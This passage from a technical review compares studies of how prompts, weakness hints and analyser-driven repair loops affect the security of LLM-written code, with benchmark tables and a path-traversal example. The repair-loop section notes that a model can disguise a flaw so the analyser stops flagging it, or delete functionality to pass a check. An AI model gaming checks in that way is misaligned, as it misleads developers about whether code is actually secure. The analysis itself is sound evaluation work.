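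The rest of the prompt can also affect security. Vero and colleagues compared plain descriptions of their backends with formal specifications that define every request and response. Without any added security advice, the specifications raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure by 3.0 percentage points for o3-mini, 1.9 for GPT-4o and 3.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of working programs rose more, by 5.8 to 9.6 points, so the models were mainly writing better code in general.

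*The Language of Security* examined the task description in finer detail. The researchers used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to divide 150 programming requests without security instructions into their parts. They then removed one part at a time, such as a noun phrase or a subordinate clause, to produce 4,320 variants for each of three languages. Three open models, Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) and Athene-V2 (72 billion), wrote code from the originals and the variants, which the researchers checked with CodeQL.

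Removing a random part of the prompt made little difference. In Python, where CodeQL found most of the flaws, the vulnerability rate went from 38.0% with the original prompts to 45.2% with the shortened ones for Phi-4, from 40.7% to 45.5% for Qwen, and from 37.3% to 39.1% for Athene. The study's text reverses the direction of this gap, but its counts match these rates. With only 150 original prompts, each difference has a margin of error of about 8 points. Longer prompts also produce more shortened versions, so they have more influence on the second rate in each pair.

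The position of the missing part seemed to matter much more. Depending on the model, 49% to 57% of the programs were vulnerable when the missing part came from the second sentence of a Python request, and 86% to 100% were vulnerable when it came from the sixth. The researchers conclude that late sentences contain important security information. But only requests with at least six sentences can lose part of the sixth, and long requests may describe riskier programs. The significance tests cannot separate these two explanations because they compared each kind of removal with all the other variants, not with the same request before the edit.

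The same problem affects the finding that the patterns were similar on all three models. If certain requests lead to vulnerable code on any model, those requests would produce the same pattern on Phi-4 and Athene, whatever the effect of wording. Some results are also based on few programs. For example, the 85% rate for Qwen in Python after removing question words such as "how" is based on 23 of 27 variants.

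Removing some words from a prompt will probably matter because it changes the task. If a request says that only authorised users may delete a file and the edit removes "authorised", the request no longer calls for a permission check. A developer who shortens a tested prompt before using it on another model should therefore keep its conditions and checks. Even an exact copy needs to be tested again by running the same tasks with and without the reminder. *The Language of Security* included no proprietary models, so it provides no direct evidence about copying a prompt to one.

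### Why the results disagree

Model size explains little of the disagreement. In BaxBench, the reminder barely affected Qwen2.5 at 7 or 72 billion parameters. It also did not help the much larger DeepSeek-V3 with cross-site scripting, although it helped R1, which is the same size. Reasoning ability better explains the differences between models in that benchmark, where the tasks, attacks and wording were the same for all of them. The explanation is only partial, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception and training a model to reason may also change other behavior.

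How the researchers measured security explains more of the differences between studies. BaxBench attacked the programs and found effects that varied by model. CodeAssay had no security tests and its analysers reported almost nothing, so it could not have reliably detected a security gain of any size. Blain and Noiseux found many flaws but used too few tasks to detect a modest change. They also ran CodeQL on the 90 programs generated with the ordinary prompt in which Z3 had found a flaw, and it flagged none of them. If a reminder had corrected all 90, a study that relied on CodeQL would have recorded no improvement.

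The effect of a reminder to write secure code also depends on the task. A reminder that halves code injection in a calculator can fail to reduce insecure storage of credentials, so a benchmark's average depends on which kinds of flaws it mostly tests.

The later studies therefore do not contradict the finding that reasoning models benefit more from a reminder. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can also reason before it answers, showed no change in *Broken by Default*, but with a margin of 19 points, the effect could still be substantial. The evidence for the finding is from early 2025, and newer models have replaced all three reasoning models behind it. If newer models already take more precautions without a reminder, a reminder may now help less than it did for o1.

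## Prompts that name the likely weakness

A weakness hint differs from a security reminder by specifying what could go wrong. It can come from the model itself, a stronger model, or someone who knows what the security tests will check.

### One task with four prompts

In one task that Yan and colleagues use, a web application must read a file name from a request, validate the request and delete the image with that name. A model that sees only this description might write:

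```python
@app.route('/deleteImage')
def deleteImage():
    name = request.args.get('filename')
    if not name:
        return 'Missing file name', 400
    os.remove(os.path.join('images', name))
    return 'Deleted'
```

This function does validate the request, because it checks that there is a file name. But a visitor who sends `../app.py` can make it leave the `images` folder and delete the application's own source code. This is path traversal, or CWE-22. A secure version replaces the line that deletes the file. It first works out the full path and checks that the path is still inside the folder:

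```python
    folder = os.path.realpath('images')
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(folder, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([folder, path]) != folder:
        return 'Invalid file name', 400
    os.remove(path)
```

The four prompts differ in what they add to the task:

| Prompt | Who names the weakness | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nobody | Nothing |
| Self-written hint | The model that will write the code | Five guesses, one of which is that an unchecked file name could let an attacker delete arbitrary files |
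| Hint from a stronger model | A larger model that sees only the task | A few guesses, possibly with standard countermeasures |
| Oracle hint | Someone who knows the security tests | Path traversal, the one weakness the tests will check |

Yan and colleagues print the first two prompts for this task. The last two rows show how other methods would handle it.

Even an oracle hint can be too narrow. Both versions of the function let anyone delete an image without logging in, and a hint about path traversal does not point the model to the missing permission check.

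### Hints that models write for themselves

Yan and colleagues tested self-written hints on six open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. The models wrote Python code for 1,071 tasks from SecCodePLT, 121 from SecurityEval and 321 from CyberSecEval. Each task targets one weakness, and the main measure is the share of programs in which CodeQL detects it.

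The average gain mentioned earlier is 1.9 percentage points across all eight models and all three benchmarks. GPT-4o gained 12.4 points on each of SecCodePLT and SecurityEval, and 8.4 on CyberSecEval. The other seven models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

Of those seven models, Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, improved on all three benchmarks, by as much as 8.3 points on SecurityEval. GPT-3.5-turbo, which is proprietary, improved on two but got worse on SecurityEval, where its rate rose from 12.4% to 22.3%, or by 12 programs. The other five mostly changed by less than 3 points in either direction. Whether a model is open or proprietary therefore does not explain which models benefit.

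The quality of the hints explains more. GPT-4o's five guesses included the target weakness in 71% of the SecCodePLT tasks, compared with 18% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. When GPT-4o named the target, its vulnerability rate for that weakness fell from 14.0% to 0.4%. But the rate also fell when all five guesses missed, from 17.6% to 8.2%. Any list of flaws may make GPT-4o more careful, as a reminder would. The experiment didn't test a prompt with only a reminder, so it cannot separate this effect from the benefit of naming the right weakness.

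The number of guesses requested, from one to ten, made little difference. In Yan and colleagues' results with accurate hints, the rates for cross-site scripting and path traversal differed by no more than half a point in seven of the eight models. These results don't support their argument that accurate hints work better for flaws with a local fix, such as cross-site scripting, than for path traversal, which can require changes in several places.

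### When the hint is correct

A self-written hint can fail because the model guesses the wrong weakness or because it cannot act on the right one. To separate these causes, Yan and colleagues told every model the correct weakness. One version of this oracle hint gave only the weakness's official name. In the other, GPT-4o also explained how the weakness could arise in the task. The table shows the SecCodePLT results for the version with the explanation. The last three columns give the rates for the target weakness.

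| Model | Own hints included the target | Plain prompt | Own hints | Explained oracle hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18% | 9.8% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 25% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 11.2% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 37% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 48% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 38% | 6.0% | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 58% | 7.7% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
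| GPT-4o | 71% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |

The smallest model, Llama 3.2, gained almost nothing from hints it generated itself but 4 points from a correct hint, so its main problem was evidently identifying the weakness. The CodeLlama models barely improved even when given the correct hint.

The two CodeLlama models differ only in size. The larger one (34 billion parameters) named the target weakness more often than the smaller one (7 billion), but did not benefit more from hints. With self-written hints, both models' rates stayed the same or rose on SecCodePLT and SecurityEval and fell slightly on CyberSecEval. With explained oracle hints, neither rate changed by more than about 2 points on any benchmark. Llama 3.2, which is newer and much smaller, could use a correct hint, so differences in training are a likelier explanation than size for whether a model benefits.

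Small differences in the table may be due to chance, especially because the SecCodePLT tasks are variations on five original problems for each weakness. Yan and colleagues also didn't test whether the programs worked, so a hint that led a model to leave out a risky step would count as a success.

Correct hints helped much less on CyberSecEval, whose tasks come from real projects. On average, the explained version of the hint lowered the rate of the target weakness by 1.2 points and the share of programs with any weakness by 0.3. These tasks triggered an average of 3.6 different weaknesses per program, and a correct hint addresses only one of them.

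### BRACE: a larger model writes the hints

The method in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, called BRACE, gives the job of naming the weakness to a separate model, the selector. In the main experiments the selector is Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters. The procedure is short:

```text
guesses = selector(task)                        # up to K weaknesses
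risks   = guesses that are in the CWE catalogue, without duplicates
advice  = official name, description and countermeasures for each risk
code    = target_model(task + advice)
```

The selector receives the task but not the correct weakness, a reference solution or any generated code. It gives reasons for its guesses, but BRACE discards these reasons and takes the explanations from a local copy of the CWE catalogue. This keeps poorly worded or invented explanations from reaching the target model. The advice ends with an instruction to keep the required functions and return complete code. If no guess is in the catalogue, the target model receives the task unchanged.

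For the file-deletion task, the selector would probably include path traversal among its guesses. BRACE would then add to the prompt a description of that weakness and the countermeasures MITRE recommends, both taken from MITRE. The target model would still have to turn this general advice into a check on one particular path.

The researchers tested BRACE on CyberNative, a benchmark with 142 test tasks each in C++, Java and Python. They compared it with a prompt that only asks for secure code. The main test used four open models, Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. A second test used six commercial models: two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. (The DeepSeek models are open but very large.)

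| Models | Task only | Security reminder | BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models | 17.8% | 33.9% | 91.2% |
| Six commercial models | 21.8% | 84.3% | 95.4% |

The percentages are the shares of programs judged safe. The 17.8% comes from first drafts that the open models wrote in a separate test, so it is only roughly comparable.

The small and commercial models performed about equally at the start and at the end, but they responded very differently to a general security reminder. The reminder produced most of the commercial models' improvement, while the small models needed a prompt that named the weakness. The commercial models also ran with optional reasoning switched off. In BaxBench, the models that responded to a reminder were mostly reasoning models, so these newer models seem to need extended reasoning less, at least on CyberNative's tasks.

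BRACE's gain over the reminder was therefore 57 points for the small models and 11 for the commercial ones. A user of a commercial assistant would gain much less than the published 57 points, mainly because the reminder alone would already produce most of the improvement.

### How BRACE's programs were judged

These results depend on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that BRACE trained to classify each program as safe or unsafe. Its verdicts were correct for 95.5% of reference programs from CyberNative. On 142 Python programs written by models and labelled by hand, 83.8% of its verdicts were correct, compared with 43.0% for CodeQL.

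The classifier missed 13 of the 60 vulnerable programs in that sample and wrongly flagged 10 of the 82 secure ones. The researchers do not say which prompts produced the sample, so the classifier's error rate could differ between programs written with a reminder and those written with BRACE. This matters because the catalogue's advice may lead models to write code with the visible features of CyberNative's safe examples, such as a length check, even when the check is wrong. The classifier also reads only the first 512 tokens of each program.

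CyberNative also doesn't test whether the code works, and some of its tasks are unsafe as written. One C++ task is to store a long sentence in a 20-character array and copy it into a 10-character array with `strcpy`, which doesn't check lengths. The sentence is too long even for the first array. With BRACE, the model shortened the sentence and copied only as much as would fit. This prevents the overflow but changes what the program prints. A developer might welcome the change, but a functional test could reject it.

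CWEval provides a better check because it runs both functional tests and attacks. On its 119 tasks, BRACE raised the average secure-and-correct rate of six open models from 49.7% with no reminder to 69.6%. A reminder alone raised it to 61.9%, so naming the weaknesses added about 8 points. A task counts as solved if any of ten programs passes, so a developer who accepts the first program would do worse.

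### The same hints for small and large models

The six models tested on CWEval include one larger, newer model from each family. All six received hints from the same selector, so their results show how the target model affects the gain.

| Model | Task only | Reminder | BRACE | Gain over reminder (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.3% | 30.3% | 42.9% | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.7% | 57.1% | 65.5% | 8.4 |
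| Gemma 3 12B | 39.5% | 48.7% | 59.7% | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 52.9% | 68.9% | 78.2% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 71.4% | 87.4% | 89.1% | 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.5% | 79.0% | 82.4% | 3.4 |

The two largest models gained least from having the weakness named, but they also had the least room to improve. With a reminder, Qwen3.6 wrote working programs for 93% of tasks and programs that were both working and secure for 87%, so better security could add only about 6 points. The six gains range from 29% to 55% of the room available in each case, with no clear trend by model size. Each gain is based on only 119 tasks, so the differences between them are uncertain.

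The pattern was similar on CyberNative's C++ and Java tasks, where the average safe rate across all six models was 52.6% with a reminder and 92.6% with BRACE. Qwen3 8B already exceeded 94% in both languages. Gemma 3 4B was the clear exception, reaching only 57.0% in C++. It reached 86.6% when the prompt contained only the names and numbers of the weaknesses, so the extra descriptions and countermeasures seem to have hurt its performance.

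Qwen3 8B, by contrast, averaged 93.7% over the three languages with the full advice and 80.0% with only the names, so it needed some of the explanations. For Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, the two versions worked about equally well. The best length for a hint therefore differs from one small model to another.

The safe rate peaked when BRACE listed three to five weaknesses, and in C++ it fell below 40% when BRACE listed 100. On HumanEval's ordinary programming tasks, BRACE barely changed the average share of working programs, but Gemma 3 4B's share fell by 4.9 percentage points.

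### Hints for hardware code

Hints seem to help small models less in a more specialised field. *HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 924 tasks in Verilog, a language for designing chips, and in C for firmware, the software built into devices. In one typical flaw, a setting should be locked after it is first written, but the generated design enforces the lock on the main interface and lets another interface overwrite the setting. The design can still pass all its functional tests.

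The tests simulate or run the code and check each requirement separately. Without security advice, models met 74% to 94% of the functional requirements on the first attempt, but only 28% to 43% of the security requirements. Size made little difference to security here, since Qwen3 14B met 30% of the security requirements and Claude 4.5 Sonnet met 32%.

Chen and colleagues then gave a selection of models three levels of hint. Level 0 described only the required functions, level 1 added a general security reminder, and level 2 named classes of vulnerability. Several proprietary models improved noticeably at level 1 and more at level 2. The smaller open models improved only slightly, even at level 2. The security of a model's code did not correlate significantly with its general coding ability at level 0, but the correlation was strong once the prompt included a hint.

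Chen and colleagues conclude that the proprietary models had security knowledge they were not using, while the smaller models lacked the necessary ability. The smaller models may also have learned too little about hardware security, and naming a vulnerability class does little for a model that has never learned the countermeasure. Almost any code model has been trained on advice against `strcpy`, but locks on chip settings are a much rarer subject.

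Training can also change how a model responds to hints. CodeV-R1 and RTLCoder, two models specialised in Verilog, wrote more secure code than their base models when the prompt contained no hint. CodeV-R1, which was trained to reason, kept improving from level 0 to level 2. RTLCoder did best at level 1 and then did worse on both security and functionality at level 2, much as Gemma 3 4B did worse when BRACE gave it more detail.

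### Six frontier models and two small ones

In *Poster* (July 2026), Ma, Ma and colleagues report a much smaller difference between large and small models. They compared six frontier models with two they class as small, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-Air. The prompts were vague, left out where the software would run, or asked for something insecure, such as turning off certificate checks. The study used 1,350 pairs of prompts in nine languages, and one prompt in each pair included security guidance.

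The guidance reduced the vulnerability rate by up to 45% for Claude Sonnet 4, the largest reduction among the eight models, and by 37% for Qwen3-4B, the smallest. It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the starting rate, but either way the smallest reduction was about four-fifths of the largest.

The printed example of a baseline prompt already tells the model to make sure the code is secure. The improved prompt keeps that reminder and adds a list of risks specific to Python, such as command injection. If the other prompts followed the same pattern, the reductions measure the benefit of adding named risks to a reminder, not the benefit of the reminder itself, which the small models in the BRACE study used much less effectively.

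Some of the improvement may also come from changing the task. Ma and colleagues reworded requests that conflicted with security to remove the conflict. Even so, up to 19% of the programs for these requests changed from secure to vulnerable, and the net gain fell to 12 points.

It is hard to assess how reliably the programs were labelled. Ma and colleagues used static analysers and experts assisted by GPT-5, and they say that the experts decided the final label. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, which produced 108,000 programs, and the poster doesn't explain how the experts managed to label so many. It also reports no functional tests. The similar gains of large and small models are therefore encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than the results of CWEval's attacks.

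### Supplied requirements and stricter code

A hint can state what the program must do instead of what might go wrong. For file deletion, the requirement might be to accept only paths inside the image folder. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, tested this approach on BaxBench in October. A Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent used only the task description to select requirements from Farinha's own security manual. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote the backend in a single call, with those requirements in its prompt.

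| Prompt | Working programs (of 28) | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security advice | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Supplied requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Oracle hint | 27 | 23 | 85% |

The requirements produced only one more working and secure program than the plain prompt, while the oracle hint, which was written from the tests, produced six more. The requirements did as well as the oracle hint in the last column, but most of that apparent gain came from a fall in the number of working programs.

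Farinha examined the six tasks where the code worked only when the prompt left out the requirements. Two failed because of coding errors. In the other four, the code was stricter than the tests allowed. For example, one program required passwords of at least eight characters, while the functional test used `pass1`. Many developers would prefer that program, so the secure-and-correct rate understates the benefit of the requirements. Still, a rule the user did not ask for can break a product that has to accept existing passwords.

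In runs where a coding agent looked up the requirements and wrote the backend itself, the number of working and secure programs fell slightly, from 16 to 15 with one framework and from 18 to 16 with another. On DualGauge, a set of 59 short Python tasks, a similar agent's programs passed all the security tests on 46 tasks, up from 26. They also passed all the functional tests on only 18 tasks, up from 12, an increase that could be due to chance. Every experiment made one attempt per task and used one Claude model, so none shows how a smaller model would respond.

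### Unused knowledge or lack of ability

Two explanations for the effect of hints recur in these studies. One is that models may know how to avoid a flaw but fail to use that knowledge until someone names the flaw. In that case, the correct name alone should help a great deal and a wrong name should help little. The other is that small models may be unable to carry out the advice, however good it is, so even a correct hint should help them little.

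BRACE's experiments with its own hints support the first explanation. When the researchers replaced the selector's guesses with random entries from the catalogue, the average safe rate of the four open models fell from 91.2% to 44.2%. With only the names of the selected weaknesses, and no countermeasures, the average was still 88.0%. The models had to supply the countermeasures themselves, so they must have known many of them already. (Even the random entries beat the reminder's 33.9%, so some of BRACE's gain may come from any detailed security text.)

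The CodeLlama results favour the second explanation, as do those from BaxBench, where the oracle hint helped Qwen2.5 less at 7 billion parameters than at 72 billion. The smaller models' results in *HardSecBench* also fit it, unless those models lacked knowledge of hardware.

In *SoK*, a survey of secure code generation, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure models' knowledge of secure coding separately from their use of it. They wrote 6,382 questions based on 456 secure-coding rules and tested the code that models wrote. The models scored well above chance on the questions, and those with higher scores wrote secure, working code more often. But many models that understood a principle still failed to apply it.

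Some programs appeared to follow the right principle but remained open to attack. In the file-deletion task, a program might remove slashes from the start of the file name but leave `../` in the middle. Asking the model about path traversal would not reveal this mistake, because the model may know to check the path and still write an inadequate check. The correlation between knowledge and secure code doesn't prove that one causes the other, since a generally stronger model would do better at both.

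Both explanations therefore seem right, but for different models and tasks. Llama 3.2 3B could use a correct hint but could rarely write one itself, while CodeLlama 34B could not use one. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 could use the name of a weakness in C++ but struggled with a page of advice. Gemma 3 is the smallest target model in the BRACE study, so those results may not extend to the models in *Decalage*, which have at most 3 billion parameters.

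### Whether the author of the hint makes the difference

In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, small models wrote their own hints and gained little. They gained a great deal with BRACE, where a 31-billion-parameter model wrote the hints for them. An obvious explanation is that larger models are better at identifying the likely weakness. On CWEval, Gemma 4 31B included the exact weakness among its first three guesses in 58% of tasks, compared with 33% for Qwen3 8B and 9% for Gemma 3 4B.

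Yan and colleagues' oracle hints, in which GPT-4o explained the correct weakness, show how much a better hint writer could have helped their models. Across the three benchmarks, hints that the six open models wrote themselves lowered the rate of the target weakness by an average of 0.7 points, while the oracle hints lowered it by 2.7. Who writes the hint therefore matters, but even the oracle hints produced a far smaller gain than BRACE's 57 points.

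Different starting rates explain some of the remaining difference. Before any hint, CodeQL found the target weakness in 4% to 27% of the open models' programs, depending on the model and benchmark, so the hints had far fewer flaws to remove than on CyberNative. But on SecCodePLT and SecurityEval, the explained oracle hints removed only about 30% of these flaws, while BRACE removed 87% of the flaws its classifier found after a reminder. BRACE also used newer models, and its tasks often had a well-known remedy.

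The choice of test may matter most. The same four small models gained an average of 10 points over the reminder on CWEval, compared with 57 on CyberNative. The selector and method were also the same, and only the tasks, the number of attempts and the way of judging them differed.

The BRACE researchers also tested a version without a separate author for the hints, in which the target model wrote a draft, looked for weaknesses in it and then repaired it. This version averaged 54.9% on CyberNative, better than the reminder but far below BRACE. The result doesn't isolate the effect of who writes the hints, because the diagnosis also came after the code and contained no text from the CWE catalogue. Neither study ran a fair comparison, which would give each small model its own hints, a larger model's hints and oracle hints in the same format, on the same tasks.

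Gemma 4 31B received its own hints in BRACE, because it was both the selector and one of the target models. On BaxBench, its secure-and-correct rate was 33.8% with no advice, 37.3% with a reminder and 42.2% with BRACE, although the share of working programs fell from 65.9% to 62.0%. Together with GPT-4o's results, this suggests that a capable model can write useful hints for itself, though a small model is more likely to need hints from another source.

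## Wrappers that check the code and ask for repairs

A wrapper looks for flaws in code the model has already written and asks the model to repair them, whereas a hint has to anticipate them. Stronger models tend to repair more of the flaws a wrapper reports. But much of the gain measured by analysers disappears when researchers check the repaired code with separate tests.

### The loop and its variants

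The basic procedure is a loop:

```text
code = model(task)
repeat up to N times:
    findings = check(code)
    if there are no findings:
        return code
    code = model(task, code, findings, "Fix these problems")
return code with a warning, or reject it
```

For the insecure `find_items` function in the first section, Bandit would report a query built from strings and give the line number. The wrapper would send this report and the code back to the model. If the model switched to placeholders, Bandit would find nothing on the second check and the loop would stop. The loop would also stop if the model deleted the query and returned an empty list, because Bandit checks only for security flaws. A well-designed wrapper therefore also runs functional tests.

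The main variants differ in what does the checking and what the model receives:

| Variant | What checks the code | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser feedback | A static analyser | The finding and its location, sometimes with an explanation |
| Self-review | The model itself | Its own criticism of the code |
| Retrieved advice | Usually an analyser | The finding, plus examples or guidelines that a search has selected for it |
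| Correction during generation | An analyser that runs after each line | The finding, before the model writes the rest of the program |

### Why a wrapper's own score is too good

Suppose 40 of 100 programs are vulnerable. The analyser detects half of these, and the model repairs 70% of the ones it detects. The number of flagged programs falls from 20 to 6, a reduction of 70%. But the model has repaired only 14 programs, so 26 are still vulnerable, and the true reduction is 35%. In general, if v is the vulnerability rate, r the analyser's recall and q the share of detected programs that the model repairs, then

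```text
flagged after repair     = v × r × (1 − q)
vulnerable after repair  = v × (1 − r × q)
```

More rounds of repair don't fix the 20 vulnerable programs that the analyser missed. If the model repaired 70% of the remaining flagged programs in a second round, fewer than 2 would still be flagged, but almost 22 would still be vulnerable.

The example is also optimistic because it assumes that every repair removes the flaw. A model can instead change the code so that the analyser no longer recognises the flaw, although an attacker could still exploit it. If 4 of the 14 repairs were of this kind, the analyser would still flag 6 programs, but 30 would be vulnerable. The example also leaves out false alarms, which send secure programs back for unnecessary changes that may break them.

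Model size could affect each of these quantities. The starting rate v differs little on average between small and large models. Recall depends on the flaws a model tends to produce, but it can depend even more on the tasks. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, analysers flagged between 4% and 94% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's working but insecure programs, depending on the benchmark.

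The repair rate q and the chance that a repaired program still works seem most likely to grow with a model's ability. With v and r unchanged, a model that repaired only 30% of the detected programs would go from 40 vulnerable programs to 34 instead of 26. A wrapper could therefore help a strong model more than a weak one, even if both started with equally insecure code.

### One round of repair on eight models

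Yan and colleagues measured something close to q when they ran one round of the loop on the eight models they had also tested with hints. In the first version, the model received only CodeQL's raw findings. In the second, GPT-4o added an explanation of why the code was unsafe and how to fix it, and in the third, each model wrote that explanation itself.

The table shows the percentage of programs in which CodeQL found the weakness that the task targeted, averaged over the three benchmarks.

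| Model | Before repair | After raw finding | After GPT-4o's explanation | After own explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.4 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 15.7 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 13.9 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 17.8 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 16.9 | 11.2 | 13.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 16.6 | 14.2 | 15.3 | 17.5 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 11.2 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
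| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.0 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 8.8 |

GPT-4o removed half of the target weaknesses with the raw finding alone. The other models removed between 13% and 34%, so having more flaws to fix doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's larger gain. With the explanation, its rate fell by 7.3 percentage points on SecCodePLT, 15.7 on SecurityEval and 8.7 on CyberSecEval. The raw finding alone produced most of this improvement, lowering the rate by 5.3, 14.3 and 9.0 points.

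The SecCodePLT figure is doubtful because the published results are inconsistent. After the explained repair, 7.7% of GPT-4o's programs reportedly contained the target weakness, but only 3.7% contained any weakness at all. Several other SecCodePLT results have the same problem.

The two CodeLlama models show no benefit from size. When given the raw finding, each removed about one in seven of its target weaknesses, although one is almost five times as large as the other. The 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 did much better than the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama.

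Explanations helped most models on SecCodePLT and SecurityEval. In one task, the model had to unpack an archive into a folder. When it was given the raw CodeQL message, it wrote a repair that still allowed path traversal, but when it was given the explanation, it wrote one that checked that each file would end up inside the folder.

On CyberSecEval, however, the explanation made repairs less effective for some models. StarCoder2's rate fell by 10.9 points with the raw finding but by only 4.0 with the explanation. Yan and colleagues suggest that weaker models apply only part of long advice, since these tasks often involve several weaknesses and the explanations averaged about 300 words. They checked 160 explanations by hand and found over 98% correct, but none came from CyberSecEval, so GPT-4o's explanations might instead have been worse there.

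Models that wrote their own explanations had mixed results. Attempted repairs raised DeepSeek-Coder's rate of target weaknesses on SecurityEval from 27.3% to 34.6%, or by about nine programs. GPT-3.5-turbo did almost as well with its own explanations as with GPT-4o's. Yan and colleagues report that GPT-4o did as well with its own explanations as with the external ones, but GPT-4o had written both, so this comparison is not very informative.

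Yan and colleagues used CodeQL both to find the flaws and to score the repairs, and they ran no functional tests. The experiment therefore measures how many of the reported flaws CodeQL no longer detected after repair, which is an upper limit on how many the models really fixed. The ranking of the models may be more reliable than the size of the gains, unless some models delete or disguise risky code more often than others.

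### Self-review and rejection without a reason

Self-review needs no analyser, so an analyser's blind spots don't limit it. In 2024, Tony and colleagues compared prompting techniques on OpenAI's GPT models. Yan and colleagues report that the best technique had the model repeatedly criticise and improve its own code, and that a template naming the specific weakness came second. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI has since replaced those models and the experiment included no small open models.

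Self-review can still leave many flaws, as it did in Firouzi and Ghafari's test of GPT-4o and in the BRACE study. In BRACE, self-review also worked much less well than hints from a larger model.

A simpler approach is to show the model its insecure code and ask for something different, without identifying the flaw. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, published in May 2026, compared this with three other methods on five models. It used ten scenarios, based mostly on MITRE's list of dangerous weaknesses, in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each scenario in each language, every model wrote ten programs with no fix and ten more with each method.

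The second method was a checklist with items such as "Validate input" and "Prevent cross-site scripting". The researchers call it chain-of-thought prompting, although it lists requirements rather than steps of reasoning. In the third, called meta prompting, each model wrote its own detailed prompt for secure coding, which the researchers added to every task. The fourth was fine-tuning on secure programs. All of these methods gave the model only one chance to produce a better program, so none of them was a loop.

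The table shows how much each method reduced the number of programs with at least one weakness, averaged over the four languages.

| Model | Shown its insecure code | Checklist | Prompt written by the model | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 54% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 42% | 50% | Not available |
| o4-mini | 11% | 37% | 42% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% | 28% | 46% | 63% |
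| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 4% | 31% | 40% | 68% |

The methods ranked in the same order for every model, including the 32-billion-parameter open one. This is some of the best evidence that a ranking of fixes can carry over between models, although none of the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The size of the gains varied more. Showing the model its insecure code helped GPT-4.1 several times as much as it helped the DeepSeek model, while the checklist and the model-written prompt had more similar effects on the two.

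The weakest method gave the model almost no information. For a web page that greeted visitors by name, the prompt included the vulnerable code and a statement that it was insecure, but no mention of cross-site scripting. With this method, three of the five models produced more JavaScript programs with weaknesses than before. A diagnosis probably makes a large difference. The researchers cite an earlier study by Fu and colleagues in which Copilot Chat fixed up to 55.5% of weaknesses when it received the analysers' warnings, though the tasks were different.

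Fine-tuning ranked first partly because the model was trained on secure solutions to the same ten scenarios used to test it. The result shows that a model can learn those solutions, but it may do much worse on a new task.

All three prompting methods also introduced new kinds of weakness in about a fifth of the combinations of model, scenario and language. Some of these would have appeared by chance in any new set of ten programs. Others came from the models' attempts to add protection. For example, models sometimes checked input with a regular expression (a search pattern) that an attacker could make extremely slow by sending carefully chosen text.

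The researchers looked for flaws with CodeQL, their own script for Go flaws that CodeQL missed, and a manual check of every program. They did not test whether the programs worked. They ran the prompting methods for the four proprietary models through GitHub Copilot but ran the DeepSeek model locally, so Copilot's own instructions may account for some of the differences between proprietary and open models.

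### Revision with retrieved advice

A wrapper can also give the model information from a source other than the analyser or the model itself. For example, if the analyser reports path traversal, the wrapper searches a collection of secure examples or guidelines and adds the best match to the repair request. In one version that Yan and colleagues describe, the wrapper retrieves earlier programs with similar flaws and shows the model how developers fixed them.

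Repair advice could be especially useful to a small model that can interpret a finding but can't work out the fix. The advice also has to suit the model, since the longer hints in the BRACE study helped one small model and seemed to hurt another.

Retrieval also makes it harder to tell what caused an improvement. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* excluded retrieval methods because the added knowledge would have obscured the effect of the analyser's findings. Yan et al. did not test retrieval either. It is therefore unknown whether retrieval helps small models more than large ones. Finding out would require giving both the same flawed programs and the same retrieved advice.

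### Correction while the model is writing

An ordinary repair loop checks a program only after the model has finished it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* tested two ways to intervene earlier. In the more successful one, called Steering, the analyser Semgrep checks the code each time the model completes a line, if the code so far is valid. When Semgrep reports a problem, the wrapper deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the finding and a recommended fix to the prompt, and the model continues from that point.

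If the same finding comes up again, the model rewrites the program from the beginning. This is sometimes necessary because the cause can be an early decision, such as importing an unsafe library that the rest of the code uses. The wrapper allows at most five such interruptions. The second method, Comment, is similar but puts the warning in a code comment.

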